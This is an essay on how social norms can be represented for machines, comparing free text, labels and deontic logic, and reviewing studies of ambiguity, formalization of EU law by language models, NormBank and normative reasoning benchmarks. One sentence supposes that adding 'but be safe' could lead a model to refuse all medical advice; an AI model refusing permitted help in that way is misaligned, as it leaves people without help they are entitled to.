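A tenant who crushes ice with a hammer early in the morning obeys the norm "no blenders before 7am" but misses its point. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that people who are competent with a norm also understand its unstated limits and priorities. They give the example of a moderator who asks a frequent interrupter to stop talking so that someone else can finish. If the interrupter then refuses to speak even when invited to, people will find him rude rather than obedient. Likewise, a shopper who brings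 12 giant cases of bottles to the "12 items or less" queue breaks no rule but annoys everyone behind her.

Arnold and Scheutz think that labels and formal rules both miss the spirit of a norm. Praise or blame for an act doesn't reveal why the norm applied in one case and not in another. A machine that learns from observation also can't tell why people don't do something. If it never sees anyone push a stranger, pushing may be forbidden, or nobody may have had cause to do it. The machine therefore has no basis for pushing a distracted pedestrian out of the way of a truck. Adding conditions to a formal rule may not help, because the cases in which a norm applies needn't share any one feature. For example, people pay for goods at counters, desks and self-checkout machines, and sometimes outside the shop if a clerk asks them to.

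Their alternative is to treat a norm as a cluster of overlapping cases and to combine learning from data with explicit reasons. They support this with invented scenarios rather than experiments. Their doubts about language models trained on human feedback date from 2023 and are less convincing now that models follow complicated written instructions. Their point about reasons doesn't depend on how good the models are, because a label still doesn't contain a reason.

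Free text can include a reason, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am because it wakes people." A reader can infer from this that hammering ice is also rude and that using a quiet hand whisk isn't. A formal rule can use the reason as a condition:

sleeperNearby, wakesPeople(x) ⇒ [F] x

This gives the right results for the hammer and the whisk, but it replaces the blender norm with a broader one without recording why people hold it. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* instead proposes guidelines that combine norms with values so that software agents can reason about when to deviate. Even a sentence that includes a reason is incomplete, because neighbours may also object to the blender as inconsiderate, in which case using it would be rude even if everyone were awake.

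The table summarizes how each format handles the seven contents:

| Content | Free text | Labels | Deontic logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude as against unsafe | Represents it, but the reader decides what follows | Only with a label for each | As predicates, but someone has to judge when they are true |
| Degree of wrongness | In words, without exact steps | One degree per label | None in KD; a ranking gives an order |
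| Praiseworthy act beyond duty | Represents it | "Good" merges it with duties | KD merges it with indifferent acts; special logics exist |
| Exception | "Unless …", often open-ended | A separate case with no link to the norm | Conditional and defeasible logics represent it and fix when it applies |
| Duty after a violation | "If you do, then …" | A separate case with no link to the violation | Not in KD; conditional and defeasible logics represent it |
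| Norm of some groups only | Names the group | Needs one label per group | Needs a separate set of norms per group, or predicates for groups |
| Point or spirit | Partly, by giving a reason | Not represented | Partly, by using a reason as a condition |

### Is free text the most expressive format?

The argument that it is has three premises:

1. Ordinary language can represent whatever a label or a deontic rule represents.
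2. Ordinary language can also represent contents that a given list of labels or a given logic can't.
3. If one format can represent everything that another can, and more, it is more expressive.
4. Therefore free text is more expressive than any given list of labels or any given logic.

The first premise is plausible because people who design labels and logics explain their symbols in words, for example by saying that F means "it is forbidden that". But the premise holds only if sentences can be any length. A ten-word rule of thumb is too short to state a defeasible theory with four rules and a priority, so the conclusion applies to free text in general but not to rules of thumb. The premise is also weak for norms that people follow but can't put into words, such as how close to stand to someone. A writer could list examples of acceptable distances, but that would only be a set of labels written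 out in words.

The third premise uses "expressive" only in the first sense, of representing a distinction. A critic can reply that a sentence can mention a distinction without giving a machine any way to use it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this objection to AI developers who write values and norms as plain text. They accept that text can express any norm, but argue that it has no structure for reasoning reliably about norms. If a developer instructs a model to "be helpful to users" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the model could conclude that it should supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving answers. The instruction doesn't settle which, because it doesn't define how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty. Adding "but be safe" could make the model refuse all medical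 advice.

This objection is too strong if it means that a machine can't use the distinction at all. Given "It is rude, but not unsafe, to run a blender at 5am", a current language model can infer that an apology is more appropriate than a safety warning. The weaker version, that the sentence doesn't determine how a machine will use the distinction, seems right. Two models, or the same model on two occasions, could reach different conclusions about whether rudeness is reason enough not to run the blender, and both conclusions would be consistent with the sentence.

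However, the problem isn't unique to text. Edelman and colleagues exempt law from their criticism because it includes precedents and procedures for interpretation, but much of that is also written in ordinary language. They describe their own alternative, structured "thick models of value", as still mostly theoretical.

Another reply disputes the second premise, because logics and lists of labels can always be extended. A logic that can't distinguish "rude" from "unsafe" can be given a predicate for each. But even if every norm can be represented in some logic, it doesn't follow that one logic can represent them all. English also acquires new words, but its speakers can usually describe an unfamiliar norm with the words they already have. Someone using a logic that lacks the right symbol has to notice this and add one before recording the norm.

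Adding a label to a fixed list also means going back over the old examples. Adding *unsafe* to Delphi as a fourth class, for instance, would have required checking which of its 1.7 million examples belonged there. With enough new labels, choosing one becomes much like writing a short judgment in words.

Extending a logic also doesn't guarantee expressiveness in the second sense. Suppose someone adds Rude(x) and Unsafe(x) but no rules that use them. The solver can store the fact that running the blender is rude, but it can't infer anything new about what the tenant may do. Like the word in the sentence, the symbol has no stated consequences, and a solver can't draw on everyday knowledge of rudeness as a language model can. Someone has to write rules to supply those consequences, for example that the neighbours' consent cancels rudeness but not danger. The blender case needs two or three such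 rules. For "rude" in general, McDowell's argument suggests that no list of neutral conditions will be enough, so some rules will have to use other evaluative predicates, such as "disrespectful", which also take judgment to apply.

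## Ambiguity, and whether translation into logic removes it

"Rude" takes judgment to apply, so two competent readers of a norm that contains it can reach different conclusions about the same act. Norms leave room for disagreement in other ways too. The table gives a norm for each of four sources of disagreement:

| Source | Norm | What readers can disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Vague word | "Keep the noise down late at night." | Whether 10:30pm is late |
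| Unstated exception | "It's rude to interrupt people." | Whether this covers telling a speaker that the kitchen is on fire |
| Unclear scope | "Don't run the blender and the washing machine after 10pm." | Whether you may run just one of them |
| Missing fact | "It's wrong to read other people's letters", applied to "reading my brother's letter" | Whether the brother asked for it to be read |

A vague word has borderline cases. Midnight is late and 6pm isn't, but no particular minute separates them. Words that seem precise can also run into cases nobody foresaw. A tenant might buy a silent blender that shakes the floor, and the people who agreed to ban blenders never decided whether the ban covers it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of general rules. Careful drafting reduces it but can't remove it. Other words have several distinct meanings. *Statutory Construction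 and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling an AI system to "minimize harm". Harm could mean only physical injury, or it could include hurt feelings and a damaged reputation, and a model might switch unpredictably between the two meanings.

Unclear scope is easy to show in symbols. Let b stand for "the blender is running after 10pm" and w for "the washing machine is running after 10pm". The norm in the table could mean F(b ∧ w), which forbids only running both at once, perhaps because together they blow a fuse. It could also mean Fb ∧ Fw, which forbids running either one. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a 2017 dispute of this type, in which a missing comma in Maine's overtime statute decided an appeal and a dairy then settled with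 its drivers for $5 million.

When a fact about the case is missing, readers disagree because they imagine different situations, even if the norm is clear. Finding out the fact would settle the disagreement. Rewriting the norm can fix an unclear scope, but it doesn't help here.

A label leaves all of this unresolved and makes it harder to notice. Suppose a crowdworker marks "running the washing machine at 10:30pm" as *acceptable*. She may think that 10:30 isn't late, or that the ban covers only running both machines at once, or she may have pictured a detached house. These explanations don't all lead to the same label for running the machine at midnight in a block of flats, and a classifier can't learn from her label which one is right. Disagreement among annotators would at least be a sign that something is unclear, but ETHICS filters it out and Scruples records the votes without the reasons.

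### Rules of thumb as generic statements

"It's rude to interrupt people" has no word such as "always" or "usually" to show how many interruptions it covers. It resembles "Birds fly", which linguists call a generic statement. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) explains that generics tolerate exceptions, so "Birds fly" is true despite penguins. A generic doesn't simply mean "most" either. "Canadians are right-handed" is false, although most Canadians are, while "Pit bulls attack children" can count as true even if very few of them do.

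Linguists write generics with an operator, Gen, that means roughly "typically". For the blender, the generic reading and the universal reading are:

- Gen[x](BlenderAt5am(x); Rude(x)): if x is an act of running a blender at 5am, then typically x is rude.
- ∀x(BlenderAt5am(x) → Rude(x)): every act of running a blender at 5am is rude.

If someone runs a blender at 5am to make a smoothie for a patient who can't chew, that case refutes the universal statement that running a blender at 5am is always rude, but not the generic statement that it is rude. The generic still supports conclusions by default. If you know only that Ana is running a blender at 5am, you can infer that she is being rude, then withdraw the inference when you learn about the patient.

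Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 language models on 20 patterns of default reasoning with generics. Several leading models did well on the 15 uncontroversial patterns, but most of the 28 either failed to distinguish default inferences from strictly valid ones or treated generics as universal statements. A model that treated norms as universal statements would condemn Ana even after being told about the patient. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered the accuracy of good models, by an average of about 11% among those that had scored above 75% without it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

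At least one pattern in the test doesn't carry over to norms. In one question, the expected answer was that "Adults have driving licenses" and "Mary doesn't have a driving license" support the default conclusion that Mary isn't an adult. The equivalent for the blender would be that if what Ana did wasn't rude, she probably wasn't running a blender at 5am. This is a poor inference because she may have had a good excuse.

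An earlier dataset tests default reasoning on rules of thumb directly. In 2020, Rachel Rudinger and colleagues had crowdworkers write sentences, called updates, that strengthen or weaken a given statement. A program then has to label each update as strengthening or weakening. Some of the statements were rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) explains that workers normally saw a statement with a premise describing a scene, but saw the rules of thumb without one. For "It's okay to cancel a job interview", one weakening update is "You are too lazy to get out of bed."

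The word "weaken" covers two different effects here. In the dataset's other examples, an update makes a statement about one scene less likely to be true. For example, if a bowling ball falls in the gutter, the woman who threw it probably isn't getting a strike. The update about laziness describes an exception to the rule that cancelling an interview is generally okay, without making the rule less true. The dataset is therefore better evidence of whether a model recognizes exceptions than of whether it knows how firmly people hold a rule.

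The wording of an update can also affect a model's answer. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases for 1,000 reasoning problems, including some about social rules. In one, being too lazy to get out of bed became lacking "the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed". If a model answers a share θ of the paraphrases of one problem correctly, the probability that it does equally well on two paraphrases picked at random is

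θ² + (1 − θ)²

and averaging this over all problems gives the model's consistency. Two models can both have an accuracy of 80% and differ widely on this measure. A model that gets every wording of 80% of the problems right, and no wording of the others, has a consistency of 1. A model that gets 80% of the wordings of every problem right has a consistency of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. None of the models tested combined high accuracy with high consistency, though all of them are now old. Strictly speaking, this is a fault in the reader, since the paraphrases were meant to leave the problem unchanged. But a free-text norm has no effect on a machine until some model interprets it, so the user of the norm still has to deal with the inconsistency.

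### Adding the missing context

One way to deal with missing facts is to write them down. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) does this for 115,000 actions from Social Chemistry 101. Its dataset, δ-Rules-of-Thumb, pairs each action with contexts that make it more or less acceptable, and gives a reason for each context. For example, the action "set a fire" comes from the rule "It's dangerous to set a fire". It is more acceptable at a BBQ and less acceptable as revenge. It is also less acceptable in a field of dry grass, "because it's likely to burn out of control".

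GPT-3 wrote the first batch of contexts, and people found only about half of them valid. Rao and colleagues trained a second model on human ratings to filter out bad contexts, then trained a smaller language model on what was left. The smaller model wrote new contexts, which went through the same filter and became training data for its next version. After two rounds of this and a stricter final filter, the dataset had 578,000 contexts. People who checked a sample judged 85.9% of it valid. The rest didn't have the stated effect or were faulty in some other way.

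These contexts can show that readers who seem to disagree actually agree. If one reader calls setting a fire fine and another calls it reckless, they may agree completely once the first mentions a barbecue and the second a dry field. However, the dataset records only whether a context makes an action more or less acceptable, not whether the action is acceptable in that context. Each context also leaves out relevant facts. Camping is an ordinary reason to light a fire, but a poor one if the campsite is a field of dry grass. A longer description rules out some of the situations readers might imagine, but always leaves more than one.

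### "Must", "may" and "shall"

Words of obligation can mislead the reader, even though they seem to make a norm clearer. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that contained no real obligation, and asked people and language models to judge them. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), the average human rating rose from 1.90 to 3.33, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 0.10 to 4.90. Across the models, "must" had the strongest effect and "have to" the weakest. Negated forms such as "must not" had a similar effect.

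The wording of the question may explain part of this result. In the main experiment, Park and colleagues asked the models whether a sentence was "deontic", and a linguist could reasonably say that any sentence with "must" in this sense is deontic, however trivial its content. When they asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o almost never answered yes for the everyday sentences, with or without the added words. The wording doesn't fully explain the gap between GPT-4o and people, since the 0-to-5 scale was explicitly about obligation.

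The effect was also easy to reduce. Giving the models four labelled examples and asking them to reason lowered the share of everyday sentences they classed as obligations from 0.88 to 0.28 on average. In a further test, Park and colleagues described 110 cases in which someone couldn't meet an obligation and asked whether compliance was still mandatory. The added words made little difference to the answers. The bias therefore seems to affect how models classify a sentence more than how they reason about a conflict. Even so, the bias is a reason not to rewrite "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" as "You must not run a blender at 5am" for the sake of clarity, because a model may then treat bad manners as a breach of duty.

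Anyone who translates norms into logic has to decide what words like "may" and "shall" mean in each sentence. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) used language models to translate a university's policies, with "must" and "shall" as cues for obligation and "may" as a cue for permission. An audit found 12 rules wrongly marked as permissions. In ten of them "may" didn't grant permission, and in the other two "may not" expressed a prohibition. On 200 clauses from leases, the classification's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.81 to 0.37, and for permissions it was only 0.04. Leases often grant permission with "shall be entitled", where "shall" doesn't indicate an obligation.

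### The argument that a formula has one meaning

The hope that logic could make rules unambiguous is older than most work on AI. Layman Allen recommended symbolic logic to lawyers in 1957 as a tool for drafting and interpreting documents. The argument for it can be put in three steps:

1. A sentence in ordinary language can have several meanings.
2. A formula in a logic with exact rules of interpretation has only one.
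3. Therefore a norm stops being ambiguous once someone has translated it into such a logic.

Step 2 is right about structure. A formula removes unclear scope, because F(b ∧ w) forbids b and w together, while Fb ∧ Fw forbids each of them.

Translation into logic does not remove ambiguity from the predicates. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, point out that nothing in the formula Cube(A) makes "Cube" mean a cube and not a room. If you replace every name with an arbitrary symbol, the result is logically identical, but nobody can tell what it is about. The meaning comes from a note in ordinary language attached to each symbol, such as "Night(t): t is late at night", and this note is as vague as the words in it. A drafter can replace it with "t is between 10pm and 7am", which removes the vagueness but changes the norm,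 since hardly anyone thinks that a noise becomes rude at exactly 10pm.

Translating a norm into logic also doesn't supply unstated exceptions or missing facts. A defeasible rule allows for exceptions, but somebody still has to think of each one and write it down. A solver can use only the facts it is given, so if nobody has recorded whether the brother wanted his letter read, it can't work that out from the formula.

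The conclusion would not follow even if every predicate were exact. A sentence with two meanings has two correct translations, and each of them is unambiguous. The translator has to choose one, and a reader who sees only the formula can't tell that there was a choice. Brunello and colleagues illustrate this with "Every student passed some exam", which they translate in three ways:

- ∀x(Student(x) → ∃y(Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))). Every student stands in the relation "passed" to at least one exam.
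- ∀x(Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x)). Every student has the single property of having passed an exam.
- ∀x(Student(x) → ∃y∃g(Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g))). Every student has a sufficient grade in at least one exam.

All three translations are reasonable, but they support different inferences. The second can't represent which exam a student passed, and only the third can represent grades. All three are true if each student passed a different exam. A reader could dispute that interpretation, because the English sentence can also mean that there is one exam everyone passed.

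### Nine formalizations of the same law

If translators choose differently, their formulas should give different verdicts in some cases. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, measured how often this happens. They had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, formalize ten provisions of European Union law, such as the conditions for lawful data processing and the definition of an unfair contract term. The comparison had four steps:

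1. Each model turned a provision into a tree. The legal consequence is at the top, yes-or-no conditions are at the bottom, and "and", "or" or their negations connect the levels.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the parts of different trees that stood for the same legal concept.
3. For each pair of trees, a solver took the most detailed concepts they shared as inputs and searched for all the combinations of inputs on which the two trees gave different answers.
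4. A language model turned a selection of these combinations into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

Vernie and Grabmair explain the method with an invented rule. An organization may keep personal data if it has a legal basis (b) and no ground for deletion applies. The rule then lists two grounds, that the retention period has expired (p) and that the person has asked for erasure (e), without an "and" or an "or" between them. One translator takes either ground to be enough, and another requires both:

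- A: b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e)
- B: b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e)

The formulas give different results exactly when there is a legal basis and only one of the two grounds applies. In a story that fits this case, a hospital's retention period for a patient's records ended last month, but the patient hasn't asked for erasure. The hospital may not keep the records under A but may under B.

The nine models produced 90 formalizations, which make 360 pairs. Some pairs shared so little structure that there was hardly anything to compare, and these nearly always came out as equivalent. Vernie and Grabmair set them aside, which left 304 pairs. About half of these were not equivalent, meaning the two formalizations gave different answers for at least one combination of facts. Some pairs differed on a single combination and others on tens of thousands.

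Checking whether two formalizations look alike didn't help find such differences. The rank correlation between the amount of structure two formalizations shared and the number of patterns on which they disagreed was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This makes sense, because replacing one "or" with an "and" leaves the rest of a tree unchanged but can change the verdict in many cases.

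The most striking disagreement was over Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as the shape of a face, to infer a person's race. It exempts the labelling or filtering of "lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the test story, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from faces. Four models' formalizations made the system illegal, four made it legal, and the ninth model's left out the disputed point. The four that made it legal treated law enforcement as a separate exemption, while the four that made it illegal also required the data to have been lawfully acquired. The scope of the wording is unclear, as with the blender and the washing machine, and the European Commission and civil society groups disagree about the same clause. None of the eight formulas is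 ambiguous, so a police force that used only one would get a definite answer and no warning that four of the others give the opposite answer.

The figure of one half is a poor measure of how ambiguous the law is. Two formalizations count as different even if they disagree only about a combination of facts that would never occur. The models also had only the text of each article, whereas a lawyer would have consulted definitions, guidelines and case law. Some of the differences are mistakes. For unfair contract terms, Kimi K2.5's formalization required two conditions where the directive requires only one. But the method can't detect mistakes that two models share, so equivalent formalizations may both be wrong.

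### Translations that run but encode the wrong norm

Wiles gives a close look at such mistakes. He asked GPT-4 to translate four English norms into a formal system written in Wolfram Language, a programming language, and then ran the code. Three of the four translations ran without an error message but encoded the wrong norm:

- Anyone who is blond or has no tie on should leave the room. The code told everyone to leave, including Alice, who was wearing a tie and wasn't blond.
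- If a manager is obliged to do something, his secretary must write it in his agenda. The code created this duty whoever had the obligation. GPT-4 had even noted in a comment that one test should produce no duty, because Dave wasn't a manager, and the code produced one.
- "A satellite must be more than 200 kilometers from the International Space Station." The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station counted as zero kilometres away.

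This is a tiny experiment, with one model from January 2024, one session and one judge. Newer models would presumably avoid these particular errors. But Wiles accepted all three translations at the time and found the errors only when preparing the 2026 paper. He saw nothing in the programs that made him stop and ask what they meant, as an ambiguous sentence can.

Larger studies also find that a translation can get the easier parts right and still be wrong as a whole. When Horner and colleagues had language models translate part of the Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic, the models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly but did less well on complete rules. With the best settings for each measure, 81% of the models' rules matched one written by experts, and the models' rules covered 69% of the experts' rules. These figures somewhat understate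 the models' performance. For example, the code requires a company to explain its priorities to customers who ask for urgent treatment, but the experts had left this out, so a model that included it lost marks.

Horner and colleagues write that "each encoding is an interpretation", and this applies to human experts too. They cite an experiment in which three experienced coders separately translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act into the same logic. Only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning. When the coders agreed on a common list of terms and started again, between 26% and 53% matched. The shared vocabulary removed much of the disagreement, as Brunello and colleagues' point about predicates would suggest, but at least 47% of the rules still differed.

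Some of the remaining errors come from deciding what a rule is about. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026), language models formalized European data protection law and checked one another's work, and people then reviewed 120 of the results. In one case, a manufacturer hires a health provider to examine its machine operators, and its personnel department asks for their anxiety scores. The law lets health professionals process such data, but not the personnel department. The models wrote a rule that treated the health programme as a whole, which extended the exception to the employer. The rule's logic was sound, and four checking models had approved it. The formalizations were most reliable where the law sets explicit conditions, as it does for the right to move your data to another company. Kaewsawee and colleagues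 had similar success with university policies, which mostly set explicit conditions, and translated 351 of 443 rules into logic. Most of the failures came from long, complicated sentences rather than limits of the logic.

### Whether formalization exposes the choice

A defender of formalization can accept all of this and call it an advantage. People were already interpreting Article 5 in two ways before anyone formalized it. The formulas replaced a vague sense that the clause was unclear with a specific case in which the two readings give opposite answers, so a lawyer can now argue about whether the exemption should contain an "and" or an "or". Two people who agree on the free-text rule "Don't run the blender and the washing machine after 10pm" might not discover for months that they meant different things, but they would discover it at once if they had to choose between F(b ∧ w) and Fb ∧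 Fw.

This seems to me the best argument for formalization, but it depends on having something to compare the formula with. Vernie and Grabmair could see the four-to-four split because they had nine formalizations and a program to search for differences. Wiles had one translation of each norm, and its errors went unnoticed for about two years, although he could read every line. Someone with a single formula will notice a choice in it only if they already have another reading in mind or test the formula on the right case.

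Ambiguity can also be exposed or reduced without logic. He and colleagues kept their rules in ordinary language and tried two remedies borrowed from law. In the first, they rewrote a rule repeatedly until different interpreters agreed more about it, much as an agency issues detailed regulations under a broad statute. In the second, they left the rule unchanged and told the interpreters which method of interpretation to use, much as courts follow established principles for reading statutes. On 5,000 scenarios taken from real conversations with chatbots, both remedies made judgments significantly more consistent. However, consistent judgments can still be inaccurate. A rewritten rule can be clear but no longer match the norm that people hold, which is also the risk in replacing "late at night" with "after 10pm".

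Nearly all the evidence on formalization comes from statutes, industry codes and institutional policies, and the results may differ for everyday norms. These norms are usually short, with few of the nested conditions that produced many of the disagreements about European law, so their structure should be easier to translate. But their vocabulary should be harder, because they rely on words like "rude" and "late" that no statute defines. They also have no official text and no court. A judge can eventually decide between conflicting formalizations of Article 5, but the only way to decide between conflicting formalizations of the blender norm is to find out what the neighbours expect, and they may never have thought about the washing machine.

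## Compositionality: deriving a verdict from parts

Neighbours who have never discussed the washing machine may still be able to reach a verdict on it, if one follows from the norms they already hold about noise and sleep. Whether it does is a question of compositionality, which can mean two things:

- **Compositional meaning.** The meaning of one norm follows from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement.
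- **Compositional verdicts.** The verdict on a combined case follows from norms about its components.

English and deontic logic both have compositional meaning, at least roughly. A reader can understand "It is rude to run a juicer at 6am" the first time she sees it because she knows the words and the pattern. In the deontic logic KD, fixed rules determine the meaning of F(b ∧ w) from the meanings of F, b, ∧ and w. A label such as *wrong* has no parts, so only the description next to it can be compositional.

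Compositional verdicts would save far more work. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts might affect whether running a blender is acceptable, such as whether it is night and whether anyone is ill. They can combine in 2²⁰ ways, more than a million. If the verdict on each combination followed from 20 separate verdicts, people would need to record only those 20.

### A waiter, an office worker and a soda

An example from Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NORMBANK*, shows why 20 separate verdicts aren't enough. It is usually okay to drink soda while working, and it is okay for a waiter to drink soda, but it is not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. For an office worker, the combination stays okay:

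| Person | Drinking soda while working, in general | This person drinking soda, in general | This person drinking soda while working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter | okay | okay | not okay |
| Office worker | okay | okay | okay |

These two cases prove that no function can take the two component labels and return the label of the combination.

1. The waiter's case requires g(okay, okay) = not okay.
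2. The office worker's case requires g(okay, okay) = okay.
3. A function returns only one value for the same input, so g can't exist.

The proof covers any procedure whose only input is the component labels, from a simple rule like "take the worse label" to a large neural network. Finer labels avoid the contradiction only if they happen to differ between the two cases. If 90% of people approved of waiters drinking soda and 95% approved of office workers doing so, some function could get both cases right. But it would be using the small difference in approval to identify the person's job, and it would fail on any two jobs with the same approval but different verdicts.

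The component labels fail because they describe typical cases. Suppose waiters drink 100 sodas in a week, ten of them on duty, and people in all jobs, waiters included, drink 200 sodas while working. If people object only to the ten sodas that waiters drink on duty, then 90% of waiters' sodas and 95% of sodas drunk at work are fine, but none of those ten are.

Ziems and colleagues call the norms for combined contexts "non-compositional and thus unpredictable". The second adjective doesn't follow from the first. Most people who have been to a restaurant can predict the verdict on the waiter, because they know that staff shouldn't eat or drink in front of customers they are serving. If this norm is one of the parts, both verdicts follow from it and the facts, since an office worker usually has no customers in front of her. The proof therefore rules out deriving verdicts from labels, but not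 from norms that contain the relevant conditions.

### NormBank: recording the combinations

NormBank, the collection that contains the soda example, records combinations directly. Each of its 155,423 norms labels a behaviour under stated conditions. The scheme borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1959 compared people in social life to actors playing roles before an audience. Every norm has a setting, such as a restaurant, and a behaviour, such as drinking alcohol. Its conditions can specify the environment (uncrowded, at night), people's roles (customer, server), their attributes (adult, male) and what else they are doing.

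Forbes and colleagues started from a situation and asked for norms. NormBank's annotators instead started from a setting and a behaviour, and thought of circumstances in which the behaviour would be *expected*, *okay* or *unexpected*. They joined the conditions with AND and OR. Spitting at a dentist's office, for example, is unexpected if:

role is dentist OR (role is patient AND behaviour is checking in)

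This condition is compositional because whether a situation meets it depends only on which of its three parts are true. The annotator chose the label for the condition as a whole, so the label is not compositional. The entry also contains no verdict on a patient who spits while rinsing her mouth in the chair.

Labeling an act without its context ignores the conditions that can make it acceptable, and stating those conditions corrects this. Delphi judged it inappropriate to yell or to ask people personal questions about their sex lives. In NormBank, yelling is acceptable when riding a roller coaster, and asking such questions is acceptable when carrying out a medical checkup. δ-Rules-of-Thumb also adds contexts to acts, but NormBank sorts the contexts into types and lets annotators combine them.

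NormBank's labels merge how people judge a behaviour with how common it is. "Expected" covers both what people are obliged to do and what they will very probably do, while "unexpected" covers both behaviour that is forbidden and behaviour that is very rare. A tenant who sings opera in the lift is therefore doing something "unexpected", even if her neighbours don't mind.

Ziems and colleagues trained three language models from 2018 and 2019 on most of the entries, then tested them on combinations of setting and behaviour that weren't in the training data. RoBERTa predicted the right label 75.4% of the time, BERT 74.6% and ALBERT 71.0%. This is consistent with the proof, because the models' input included words like "waiter" and "working", and the models could use what they had learned about both.

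The quality of the labels is less clear. When other people checked a sample of NormBank's entries, a majority judged only 55% correct. Some of these raters may have known less than the annotators. One annotator wrote that Cambodians normally honour their ancestors at Cambodian New Year, and a rater unfamiliar with the tradition marked this as unexpected. The annotation task also rewarded unusual contexts, which are harder to agree about. Raters accepted more of the entries that a version of GPT-3 wrote (61.1%), possibly because its contexts were more ordinary. Still, a classifier that matches 75.4% of NormBank's labels may be right about the norms much less often.

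Even if every label is correct, one case can meet the conditions of two entries. Ziems and colleagues note that people expect a professional dancer to dance, but don't expect it of an adult visiting a dying relative in hospital. A professional dancer visiting her dying father in hospital fits both descriptions. People would know which norm takes priority, but NormBank's scheme has no way to record that one entry outranks another.

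### What logic can and can't combine

KD settles the verdict for some combinations of acts. Let b stand for running the blender and w for running the washing machine:

- Fb implies F(b ∧ w). If you must not run the blender, you must not run both machines.
- Ob and Ow together imply O(b ∧ w). If you must run each machine, you must run both.
- Pb and Pw together imply nothing about P(b ∧ w). If you may run each machine, it remains open whether you may run both.

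An act is permitted in KD if it happens in at least one acceptable world. Suppose there are exactly two acceptable worlds, one where only the blender runs and one where only the washing machine runs. Running either machine is then permitted, but running both is forbidden. This is the right result for a flat where running both blows a fuse, and it follows the same pattern as the soda example.

A defeasible theory can represent the waiter's case, but only with an extra rule:

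- r1: working ⇒ [P] drinkSoda
- r2: waiter ⇒ [P] drinkSoda
- r3: waiter, working ⇒ [F] drinkSoda

A priority between r1 and r2 would make no difference because they give the same verdict. Someone who knows about waiters has to write r3 and rank it above both. A solver can then derive the verdict for any waiter without changing the office worker's permission.

When rules conflict, the verdict depends on their priority, as it did when the patient's need outranked the neighbours' sleep. *NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) gives a similar case, in which one rule forbids apprentices to enter an archive and another permits entry for an emergency rescue. A solver can't derive from these two rules alone whether an apprentice may enter during a rescue. Kaewsawee and colleagues therefore recorded in a separate annotation which rules override which.

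A program can also give correct verdicts without deriving them from the rules. Zhang trained small language models on cases like the apprentice's. A model trained only on the verdicts got all of them right, but it correctly identified the rules and facts behind a verdict only 10% of the time, and it never fully explained why a wrong verdict was wrong. Training on the reasons for correct verdicts raised the 10% to 100%, but the explanations of wrong verdicts were still never fully correct. Those explanations were structured answers that counted as correct only if every field was right, and the models did get some fields right. When there are only a handful of possible verdicts, a model can learn to pick the right one from superficial cues, so its accuracy is weak evidence of whether it could handle a new combination of rules.

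### How language models draw inferences from norms

When norms are written as free text, a language model or a human reader has to combine them. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, October 2025) tests the simplest steps this involves on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4, all from 2024. The test has 11 single-premise inference patterns, such as "You must do A, so you may do A", and eight syllogisms, which apply a general rule to a person.

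GPT-4o did best overall. It answered 84.2% of the single-premise problems correctly, and 97.0% when the prompt included one solved example of each pattern. Without examples, it accepted the step from "must" to "may" only 56.7% of the time. But it always accepted the contrapositive, the step from "You may not do A" to "You don't have to do A", which is logically equivalent.

Some of this inconsistency comes from the wording. One of the five phrases for permission was "can choose to". Given the premise that you must take care of your health, GPT-4o did not conclude that you "can choose to" do so. Most English speakers wouldn't either, because "can choose to" suggests that you may also choose not to. But if all five phrases were equally common, this one would account for fewer than half of GPT-4o's errors on the pattern.

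GPT-4o's accuracy on inference problems varied with what they were about, so it was not relying only on their form. It scored 94.0% on single-premise problems that agreed with common sense, 87.3% on problems with made-up words such as "flibbertigibbet", and 72.3% on problems that contradicted common sense, such as one saying that nobody has to care for their children. This matters for norms because the ones people most need to write down for a machine are often those it would not predict.

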